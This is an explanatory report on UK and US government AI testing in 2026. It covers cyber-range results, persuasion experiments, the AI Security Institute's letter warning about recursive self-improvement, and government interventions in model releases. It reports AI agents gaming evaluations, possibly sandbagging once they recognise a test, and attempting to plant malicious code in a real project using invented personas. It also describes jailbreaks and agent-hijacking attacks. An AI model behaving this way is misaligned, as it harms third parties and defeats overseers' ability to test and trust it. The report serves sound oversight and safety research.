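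GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that it finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

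The institute was struck by both the models' methods and their success rate. Given a goal but no hints, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour the institute had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute had raised its forecasts of cyber capability throughout 2026, but progress still exceeded them, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare in *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

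However, the institute had misconfigured a router in the range, which let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, though they still had no login details. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the institute as calling this a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence about what these models can do once inside such a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could get in. The institute plans to test the two separately in the next version, with one starting position outside the network and one inside.

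### Who sees the results, and when

The institute shares much of what it learns with others before the public, and may never publish some of it. According to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, the institute uses its findings in day-to-day work with AI companies, national security partners and international counterparts, partly to help companies decide how to release their models. It also advises ministers directly.

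The institute tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November 2026, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. The institute published the Zero Energy results on 1 December. The NCSC published advice based on them the same day, so it must have seen them in advance. Its advice to organisations was to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known weaknesses within hours rather than days.

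There is a reasonable case for preparing advice before publishing a worrying result, since publishing first would help attackers at least as much as defenders. But this meant the public did not learn how well the model had done until about two weeks after its release. A voluntary arrangement also does not oblige a company to delay a release because of what the institute finds.

The short testing period may also explain why the samples are so small. Four days leave little time to run 40 long attempts and then examine what the model did in each. Money alone is unlikely to be the reason, since 40 runs would cost less than $7,000 at the price of a median GPT-6.2 Astra run.

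### Measuring persuasion

To compare models with people in chemistry and biology, the institute wrote sets of questions and gave them to experts with doctorates or equivalent experience, who scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology. It has since found that the best models far outperform the experts in biology, but notes that knowledge alone does not make a model as useful in a laboratory as a skilled researcher.

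Researchers have to test persuasion by measuring its effect on people, because there are no correct answers to score against. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a study involving the institute, reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers recorded their plans before collecting the data (preregistration), which makes it harder to report only the flattering results. They compared AI systems with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships.

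The AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the experts, even when the experts chose their own topics, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to give real money to Save the Children. This result is important because someone who reports a change of opinion in a survey may not act on it.

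To find the reason for the AI's advantage, the researchers restricted it to human speed and human-length messages. Experts who had received coaching could then match it. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying a lot of information quickly, rather than from special insight into the listener. This limits how far the result applies, because the experiments covered only written conversation, and a canvasser at the door or a candidate on television doesn't have to compete with an AI's typing speed.

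With thousands of participants, this study can detect differences that ten runs on a cyber range would miss. It also measures effects on real people, while a cyber range can only simulate the organisation under attack.

### What a test result can establish

The institute described its Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. A model that completes a task can certainly do at least that much, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues, but one that fails might still have succeeded with more tokens, better software or a skilled person guiding it. For example, in April AISI warned against reading much into Mythos Preview's failure on Cooling Tower, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network before it reached the industrial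 part. The newer version completed the range soon afterwards.

Although these results are a lower bound on what a model can do in the simulation, it might achieve less against a real company. Several features of Zero Energy made the attack easier. It had automated protection but no security staff to notice an intruder and respond. The institute had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services or real users, and these differences could make a real network either harder or easier to attack.

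Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results were not proof that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or evidence that it could evade a capable security team, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported. Many real networks, however, are less secure than the simulated one. Haigh also thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly finds.

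The public versions of the Astra models have safeguards against such use, which the institute had disabled for the test. This difference between the test and ordinary use matters, but it may not last. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Haigh expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027.

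Other evaluators have tried to narrow the gap by using real products. The AI security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra real software and hardware to attack, with challenges at four levels of difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones, 39% of the hard ones and none at the highest level. These mixed results are a useful check against reading too much into a perfect score on one simulated network. The UK institute has also moved closer to real systems, though for defence. Over two weeks in 2026, its staff used models to look for security mistakes in a copy of its own research platform, and AISI reported finding and fixing several.

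The floor argument also holds only if the model completed the task in the way the testers intended. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that reaches the goal through a flaw in the test may lack the skill the test is supposed to measure, so a count of successes can be too high as well as too low. Testers have to read the record of what the model did, and AISI has published software to help them.

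Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In April 2026 the institute put an AI agent in one of its isolated test environments. Despite precautions, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed part of the history of its research. A model that knows this much could deliberately do badly. In a test of ability, that would only lower the result, which is already a minimum estimate of what the model can do. The problem is more serious for tests of behaviour, which the International Report's finding about test detection had already put in doubt.

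### The July 2026 incident

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as part of a test. The institute encountered a version of this problem in July 2026, while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one in 122 runs across seven models. It had switched off the developers' filters for cyber misuse, as usual, and had left the agents connected to the internet so that they could download tools.

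The institute counted 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real harm, but admitted that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on a person being vigilant.

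Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor comparison of how the two models tend to behave. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. Most of the actions also belonged to a single line of activity by one agent.

The activity began on 25 July, and the institute's security team noticed it on 28 July, when general monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Within about an hour of the alert, the institute had stopped all related evaluations, isolated the machines and cut off its own staff's access to the most capable models. It did not yet know how many other runs had gone wrong, and checking all of them took days. It made the incident public on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

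Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were trying to complete a difficult task, and in some runs the institute had accidentally made it harder by giving faulty instructions that led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The faulty instructions do not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same with correct ones. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the institute had also not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. Such instructions had not seemed necessary in earlier tests. The institute accepted that it had been too slow to reconsider the risks of internet access as models improved.

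It is still unclear whether the agents understood that the people were real, and AISI described its evidence as mixed. The incident would be more troubling if they did, because it would point to a problem with the models themselves rather than mainly with how the test was run. A government body disclosed its own mistakes in this case, which is hard to reconcile with some commentators' suspicion that the string of similar incidents that summer was a stunt to advertise how powerful the developers' products were.

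The institute promised three main changes. Staff would have to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default, new real-time monitoring could block forbidden actions, and test designers would assume that a capable model might exceed its instructions. It also planned an independent review by METR. On 1 October, AISI reported which security changes it had made and what work remained, and on 23 October it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. It had also begun to test for the same behaviour deliberately, and reported in September that GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

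When the institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November, it kept the range off the internet and monitored the model's actions separately. This makes the test safer but a little less realistic, because a real attacker can go online for tools and information. That seems to have mattered little here, since the models built what they needed. Configuration errors have been harder to eliminate. After July the institute promised extra checks on how its tasks were set up, but its review of Zero Energy still missed the misconfigured router.

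## The UK institute's letter to the Prime Minister, November 2026

The institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), dated 29 November. They asked whether people can stay in control of AI while companies use it to build their next models. The question is broader than the institute's tests, which show what a particular model can do.

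### From the institute to Parliament

In the week before the letter, a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take services offline. On Saturday 28 November, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, and asked what they were seeing in their own research. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) reports in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that the letter reached Burnham on Sunday.

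On Monday the Prime Minister read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, the MPs who chair specialist parliamentary committees. Downing Street announced its response at 3.14 pm, and the letter went online about ten minutes later at his request. That evening he sent the MPs a two-page follow-up, the *PM letter to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026). He had also seen the Zero Energy results, which the institute did not publish until Tuesday, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported.

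Downing Street responded the day after the letter, which is very fast for scientific advice, but it had probably discussed at least part of the response with the institute beforehand. The directors wrote that the institute would publish draft standards within weeks, and Downing Street's announcement included those standards in its plans for the G20.

### What the directors argued

The letter is mainly about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable one without human involvement, and the new system then does the same. The directors thought this prospect had "come a lot closer in recent months", The Straits Times reported. They drew on the institute's three years of research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia.

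In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work on 26% of the company's research tasks, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI played a substantial part in more than 90% of the research, but Anthropic had not yet seen AI develop a new model fully autonomously. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed AI agents that did the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.

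The directors argued that even partial automation is dangerous, because AI may produce more code and experiments than people can check. Based on the OpenAI figure, a researcher who spent all day checking the agents' output would have about ten minutes for each hour the agents worked. Companies would therefore have to give some of the checking to other AI systems, and any mistakes those systems missed could affect the next generation of models.

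Outsiders may not notice this happening, because companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release and may never release some of them. Developers also decide how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether they keep to their own limits. The directors added that clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Waiting is especially risky in this version of the evidence dilemma, since the evidence might come too late to be useful.

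The institute saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. A company that claims to have the problem under control therefore cannot yet prove it, though the lack of evidence does not show that the techniques will fail.

### How certain they were

The directors were "highly uncertain" about their main conclusion, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They thought progress might speed up significantly as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. They also said that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and new training data, and by the inability of AI systems to interpret ambiguous results on their own.

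Such a hedged warning is more useful for some decisions than for others. A Cabinet committee costs little, so even a small chance that the directors are right could justify one. A law restricting how companies develop AI would be expensive if the danger turned out not to be real, and the words "highly uncertain" give ministers little help in deciding whether to pass one.

The directors' warning lost some of its uncertainty as others repeated it. Burnham read their caveats to MPs, but he also said that "we're at the tipping point", which is firmer than anything he quoted from the letter. HeadTopics' *PM Andy Burnham Lacks AI Urgency Amid Warnings of Recursive Self-Improvement Risks*, a summary of a Daily Mail article, says the directors warned that AI systems had already advanced beyond meaningful human control, which is a much stronger claim than the one in the letter.

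A more serious weakness, which the directors acknowledged, is that many of the figures are the developers' own estimates. Twelve days before the letter, Salvaggio (2026) had criticised similar evidence in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. His example was a report that Anthropic had commissioned from METR, which estimated that Anthropic's models had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with coding, with substantial uncertainty. But Anthropic had redacted the most useful evidence behind the estimate, saying it might help competitors. The company was also about to sell shares to the public, hoping for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, and investors may pay more for a company whose product seems to be improving itself.

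The directors' defenders can point to the institute's own tests, which also show rapid progress. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced Burnham's comments to the institute's estimates of how quickly cyber abilities are growing. Those estimates are independent of the companies' figures, but they measure how well models attack computer systems, not how much AI speeds up AI research. The hours that agents work do not measure that speedup either, since much of their work may be of little use.

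### What the government announced

10 Downing Street presented its measures together, but they differed greatly in how firm and how new they were.

| Type | Measure | Position on 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Decision taken | A Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham as chair | New |
| Decision taken | An investigation into the DWP attack and a review of all departments' cyber defences | New, in response to the attack |
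| Decision taken | An offer of the institute's expertise to other countries | Extends an existing policy |
| Money committed | £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils | Already in the Budget, on top of £200 million from the last Spending Review |
| Bill pending | The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Parliament had not yet passed it |
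| Aim | New international standards from the institute | Due before the G20 meeting in Miami |
| Aim | A "Manchester Compact" on AI | For agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027 |

The government did not say how much of the £500 million would go to the institute. The institute's annual budget is roughly $80 million, judging by ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), which put the American centre's budget at about $10 million, or an eighth of the institute's.

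The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would regulate organisations that could be attacked, not AI developers. It would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend those rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It does not cover government services. Ministers promised an amendment, but it would only commit them to reviewing whether to include these services, so the bill would not immediately apply to the department that had just been attacked.

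None of the measures was a law on frontier AI. Labour's manifesto had promised binding regulation of the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not introduced a bill by December 2025, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. The standards the institute promised for monitoring models, managing risks and disclosing automated research are also voluntary. Stuart Harvey, who runs the company Datactic, told ITPro that laboratories were unlikely to volunteer for scrutiny, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there.

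The government had already answered such demands in general terms in September, when a spokesperson told LBC that no country could tackle the risks alone. This is a good argument for an international agreement, but it does not justify waiting for one before passing a national law.

### The Manchester Compact and the Palace principles

Burnham proposed four "guardrails" for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and out of the hands of bad actors.

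The guardrails on openness and independent checks are the easiest to turn into rules, because an outsider can tell whether a company has reported an incident or admitted an inspector. They also directly address the directors' complaints about secrecy. The promise of human control is harder to keep, because the directors had found no reliable evidence that anyone knows how to guarantee it for much more capable systems. The last guardrail is so broad that almost any government could claim to meet it.

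The summit is due in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham said that waiting until then to act would be too late, but no other government had agreed to the compact when he announced it. President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

A separate initiative produced a text sooner. On 4 December, King Charles hosted a reception at Buckingham Palace to present ten principles for AI, which Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had helped develop. Burnham and Hassabis attended. The principles include the ideas that people should remain responsible for the most consequential decisions and that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) reported that the Ditchley Foundation,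 which helped run the discussions, said the principles were not meant to prescribe a system of regulation. Hassabis praised the initiative for looking beyond regulation. The companies therefore endorsed some of the compact's general aims without accepting any duty to admit inspectors or report incidents.

### How much the letter caused

Much of the government's response had begun before the letter. Burnham told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that he would make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency and seek common principles and standards to ensure transparency and access, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). He had therefore outlined the compact two months before it was named. The Palace principles also grew out of a meeting the King held in September.

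The offer to other countries went even further back, to April, when Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said that Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada on AI security, as Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reported. The DWP attack is a more obvious cause of the new cyber reviews. Burnham said that its speed and nature indicated the use of AI tools, and that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. But these attacks involve people misusing AI, and they are little evidence of whether AI will soon build its own successors.

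The letter is a better explanation for Burnham's urgency and his new emphasis on self-improvement. In September he said he did not want to be a "doom-monger", as *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. By the end of November he was talking about a dangerous tipping point. His calls to Amodei and Hassabis are also part of the explanation, but the letter and the calls were not fully independent sources, because some of the institute's evidence came from Amodei's company. Burnham also credited his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, with greatly improving the government's understanding of AI. He admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules*.

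Of the government's decisions, the letter is most likely to have influenced the creation of the new Cabinet committee, though officials may already have been planning it. Without the letter, Burnham would probably still have pursued a G20 agreement and responded to the cyberattack, but he would have had less authority when he told MPs that people might lose control of AI.

### An institute inside a ministry

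The institute could reach the Prime Minister so quickly partly because it belongs to the government. It is a directorate of DSIT, the science ministry, and grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also AI adviser to Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer. This closeness has a practical reason too, as the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments can test for national security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

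The disadvantage is that ministers have considerable control over the institute. When Peter Kyle renamed it in 2025, he also announced that its scientists were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counts as bias. In its *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, the AI Now Institute objected to the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory, which AI Now took as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

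Parliament has had less access to the institute than the Prime Minister has. On 7 September 2026, the Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) wrote to de Zoete to complain that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. MPs saw the November letter within a day because Burnham wanted them to. If he had kept it private, they might not have known it existed.

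The letter is some evidence that the directors can speak frankly. They told Prime Minister Burnham, whose government had no frontier AI law, that developers were setting their own limits and that outsiders often could not check them. But Burnham was already seeking an international agreement, so the warning helped him. Advice he did not want to hear would be a better test of the institute's independence.

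The institute also depends on the companies for access to their models. In September it told MPs that Anthropic had not given it, or any other safety agency outside the United States, the Mythos 5.1 model to test before release, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο βασιλιάς Κάρολος σε ρόλο διαμεσολαβητή*. Needing the companies' goodwill gives the institute a reason to avoid offending them, even if it never acts on that reason.

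The LabourList contributor suggested making the institute the regulator of advanced AI. Depending on the law, this could give it the power to demand access to a model like Mythos 5.1, and a legal status that ministers could not change just by announcing it. But companies might become more guarded with a body that could punish them, and stop volunteering internal figures like those the November letter relied on. A law could require them to disclose specific figures, but only if legislators knew which ones to ask for.

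## The US testing centre and the government's part in model releases

Most of the leading AI developers are American, but the US government's testing centre is small and has no legal power over them. In June 2026 the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, and two weeks later it persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models. The centre tested the models in both cases, but other officials made the decisions.

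### Three names in three years

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023, under Biden's executive order on AI. Its job was to assess AI risks, publish safety benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and bring companies and researchers together. Trump revoked the order within a week of returning to office. On 3 June 2025 his Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

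The centre's mission changed along with its name. It would still test models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, but it would also compare American models with foreign ones, check the foreign ones for back doors, and resist what the administration saw as excessive regulation by other governments. About a year later, NIST dropped "Safety" from the name of a related consortium of some 280 organisations, though FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists risks and chemical and biological security among the subjects the consortium still covers.

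Trump signed his "Super Intelligence" order on 29 September 2026, and within two weeks news reports were calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 change, which altered the centre's purpose, this one seems to have altered only its name. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* pointed out that the order defines the new term as the same technologies that federal law already calls AI. The duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are also much the same as those Lutnick announced in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

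### Money, leaders and agreements

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the centre's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it included half of a $10 million government loan spread over two years. The British institute had almost six times that amount, and more than three times as many staff.

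The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. Transformer reported that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April 2026, four days after he started, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs the Commerce Department office above the centre, then became acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). The technical staff have a better reputation than this turnover might suggest, and include Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on model alignment (getting models to do what people intend).

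Like the British institute, the centre depends on voluntary agreements to see models before release. It announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, and had renegotiated its earlier ones to fit Lutnick's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. Experts from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce and contribute secret knowledge about weapons, which the centre's small staff may lack.

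As in Britain, developers do not have to act on the test results. The agreements also seem to have been politically awkward. The Commerce Department removed the web page about them the same month, without explanation.

### What the DeepSeek studies found

The centre's best-known public reports are on Chinese models, which Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to evaluate. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The largest differences were in security. Using a common jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), testers got DeepSeek's most secure model to answer 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow planted instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In simulations,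 hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Lutnick used the results to argue that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security figures support a warning to companies that build agents. His broader claim is harder to defend, particularly on cost. The centre found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but it had chosen a small American model, GPT-5 mini, for the comparison. According to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*, the centre acknowledged limits to this comparison.

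The follow-up study, which CAISI (2026) published on 1 May, is a better guide to how the centre measures ability. The centre tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks in five fields. The table shows six of the benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult hacking challenges | 71% | 46% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 60% | 44% |
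| Abstract puzzles | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Fixing faults in real software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| School mathematics competition | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The centre combined the results using a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). If the ability equals the difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The centre found the values that best fit all the results and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving.

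The centre concluded that the DeepSeek model was roughly level with GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own results put it level with American models only two months old. Both findings could be accurate, because they came from different tests. The centre says it chose its tests before seeing the results, which guards against picking those that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to check that it was running the model properly.

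The eight-month figure still depends on the choice of tests. The centre gave the five fields equal weight, although hacking and abstract puzzles had only one test each. DeepSeek did badly on both but nearly matched the best American model on mathematics. The centre could reply that a test on which every model scores above 90% does little to show which is better. A harder problem is that independent researchers can't check the questions in the program-rewriting test because it is secret, although the secrecy does stop developers from training on the answers.

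The 2026 study reversed the centre's earlier finding on cost. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. This contradicts the account Lutnick had given seven months earlier, and is good evidence that the centre's staff could still publish results that did not suit him.

The gap may also be closing. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, performed like an American model from the previous December, and in cyber tasks like one from February. That is close to the British institute's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 resisted every publicly known hijacking attack the centre tried. It refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without a stated harmful purpose. Anyone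 who downloads the model can remove its safeguards in any case.

In June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer. Yet the GLM-5.2 report is dated 8 July but contains a share valuation from 17 July, so the ban either allowed exceptions or took effect later. In late November that report was still the latest assessment on the centre's home page. It includes American models mainly for comparison with GLM-5.2, which is Chinese. According to the Associated Press, Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

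### The order of 2 June 2026

The government's growing role in releases began with Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed officials in April. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which asked agencies to design a voluntary process for examining such models before release. The order gave the leading role to the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency rather than the testing centre. These agencies were to develop classified tests of cyber ability and decide which models counted as "covered frontier models", according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026).

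Under the process, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reported that a draft in May had allowed 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department contains the centre, to the officials the agencies had to consult.

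The law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) noted that the order expressly created no licensing or approval requirement. Agencies had until 1 August to design the process. Both episodes that followed came before that deadline.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work.

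On 12 June, the government sent Anthropic an export-control order. Such controls normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad, but this order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it cut off access for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

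The concern turned out to be a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. They had got Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. According to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026), officials feared that the jailbreak gave the public access to the abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic disagreed, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same weaknesses and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

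Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but others can check its claim because it named specific models, including some that belong to competitors. The government has published no technical case for the order. Officials could fairly argue that they had to act before they knew how far the jailbreak extended. That would justify a short suspension, but it does not explain a ban based on nationality, since an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

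The centre seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence. It attributed the order to a struggle between people close to the President, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Wiles and Bessent later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access.

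Anthropic trained a new classifier (a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests), which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. According to Anthropic, the centre tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

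According to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*, the release was conditional on Anthropic agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on future models, and Commerce kept the right to reimpose controls if the company broke its promises. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

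### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI delayed the public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* that about 20 partners approved by the government received the model first. OpenAI complied voluntarily, with no export-control order this time, though the government had just forced a competitor's models offline.

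OpenAI said this kind of access should not become permanent. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the case for extensive safety testing but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. The two are separate because testing how dangerous a model is does not show which 20 organisations deserve to use it first, and early access can be worth a great deal of money to them.

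The centre then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Commerce officials cleared the model, which went on general release on 9 July, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. The process took less than half of the 30 days the June order had envisaged.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Export-control order | None; a request that OpenAI accepted |
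| The centre's part | Tested the model and its old and new safeguards | Ran extra tests during the preview |
| Who decided | Commerce Department, under pressure from senior officials | Commerce Department |
| Restricted | 12 June to 1 July, with some access to Mythos 5 from 26 June | 26 June to 9 July |

The centre's findings probably mattered more to the releases than to the restrictions. They did not prompt the action against Anthropic, which followed Amazon's report. But when Lutnick lifted the controls, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and the centre was the part of the department with the expertise to do so. In OpenAI's case, the tests came directly before the approval.

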